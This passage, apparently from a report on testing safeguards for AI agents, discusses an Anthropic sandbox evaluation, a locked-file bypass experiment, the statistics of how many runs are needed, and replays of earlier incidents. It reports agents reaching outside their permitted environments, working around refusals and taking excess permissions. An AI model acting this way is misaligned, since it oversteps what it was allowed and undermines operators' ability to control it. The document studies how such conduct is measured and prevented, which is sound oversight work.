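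Anthropic's Siren evaluation, published on 24 November 2026, is probably the closest in subject. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that the evaluation gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the permitted environment would have helped with each task. Attempts to reach outside resources were counted separately from misuse. Claude Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, the rates were between 0.6% and 1.6%.

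Stating the environment's rules reduced the number of attempts, further evidence that prohibitions help. Anthropic sensibly recommends combining instructions with technical limits on files and network access. However, Exame mentions no test in which Anthropic removed tools, so the results it reports can't show how much removal would add. The models also ran without the safeguards of released products, and the rates don't estimate how often such attempts occur in everyday use.

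The wider research has a similar gap. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named two main unresolved problems in authorization for agents: enforcing rules at the moment of a tool call, and limiting what a series of individually permitted calls can do in combination.

### How many runs are enough

A small test can easily make a measure look perfect. In the locked-file experiment, the two best instructions produced no workarounds in 50 runs with each model. If the true bypass rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no bypass in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

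p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that bypassed a control after 5.8% of refusals would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing 50 runs without a bypass. The tested model's true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 50 clean runs can't show that.

| Refusals tested, with no bypass | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

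Dividing three by the number of runs in which the agent met a refusal gives a quick approximation. Other runs are excluded because they gave the agent nothing to bypass.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one task usually aren't. In the locked-file experiment, the 50 runs came from only five tasks. If every run of a task went the same way, the test would contain only five observations, and the highest rate consistent with a clean result would be 45%. Real runs presumably fall somewhere between full independence and identical outcomes, so an operator learns more from ten runs each of 100 tasks than from 200 runs each of five. The UK institute's researchers similarly warned that the 19 actions they counted reflected "a few connected behaviors" and were not 19 separate cases.

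Comparing two arms takes more runs than checking one. In the invented results above, adding removal to a prohibition cut the bypass rate from 6% to 2%. The office would need roughly 370 refusals in each arm, or about 1,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 per arm, it would expect three bypasses under the prohibition alone and one with removal added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small office can't run this test for every rule it writes, but a developer or a large company could, and could publish the results.

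### Replays and new models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested new safeguards on incidents they already knew about. ANI reports that Anthropic's detection and blocking tools stopped every case in its October review. OpenAI replayed situations where its long-running model had misbehaved. According to Benzinga, the new monitor caught significantly more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated the remaining failures as low severity. In one, the model started a coding session with higher permissions than it needed.

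These replays were worth doing because a safeguard that failed on a known incident would clearly be inadequate, but passing them is weak evidence that a safeguard would stop new incidents. The people who built the safeguards knew what the agents had done and could design for it. The known incidents are also only the ones that somebody noticed, so they may leave out whatever is hardest to detect. And if a replay ends when the safeguard blocks the recorded action, we can't tell from it what the agent would have tried next. The earlier behavior of OpenAI's model suggests that it might have tried something.

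A fairer test would use incidents that the safeguard's designers had not seen. For example, a company could build its safeguard from the incidents it found before September and test it on those it found later. It could also ask outsiders to write new tasks without telling them how the safeguard works. Small samples would still be a problem, because a safeguard that stopped all of ten unseen incidents could have a true miss rate as high as 26%.

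Results for one model may not predict results for the next. In Siren, the misuse rate fell from 25.8% in Mythos 5 to at most 1.6% in Mythos 5.2. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, although this comparison is rough because the actions are connected. Anthropic said that many of the behaviours in its incidents "have changed considerably" from one generation of models to the next, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

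An operator should therefore repeat the test whenever the model changes, and the result could change in either direction. Suppose a new model lowers the research office's bypass rate under a prohibition from 6 per 100 refusals to 0.6. At 50 refusals a month, that is about one bypass every three months. If removing the tool still means 70 fewer completed tasks a month, the office would lose more than 230 tasks for each bypass prevented, even if removal stopped every bypass. If the new model could write its own substitute for the missing tool, the office would lose those tasks without preventing any bypasses.
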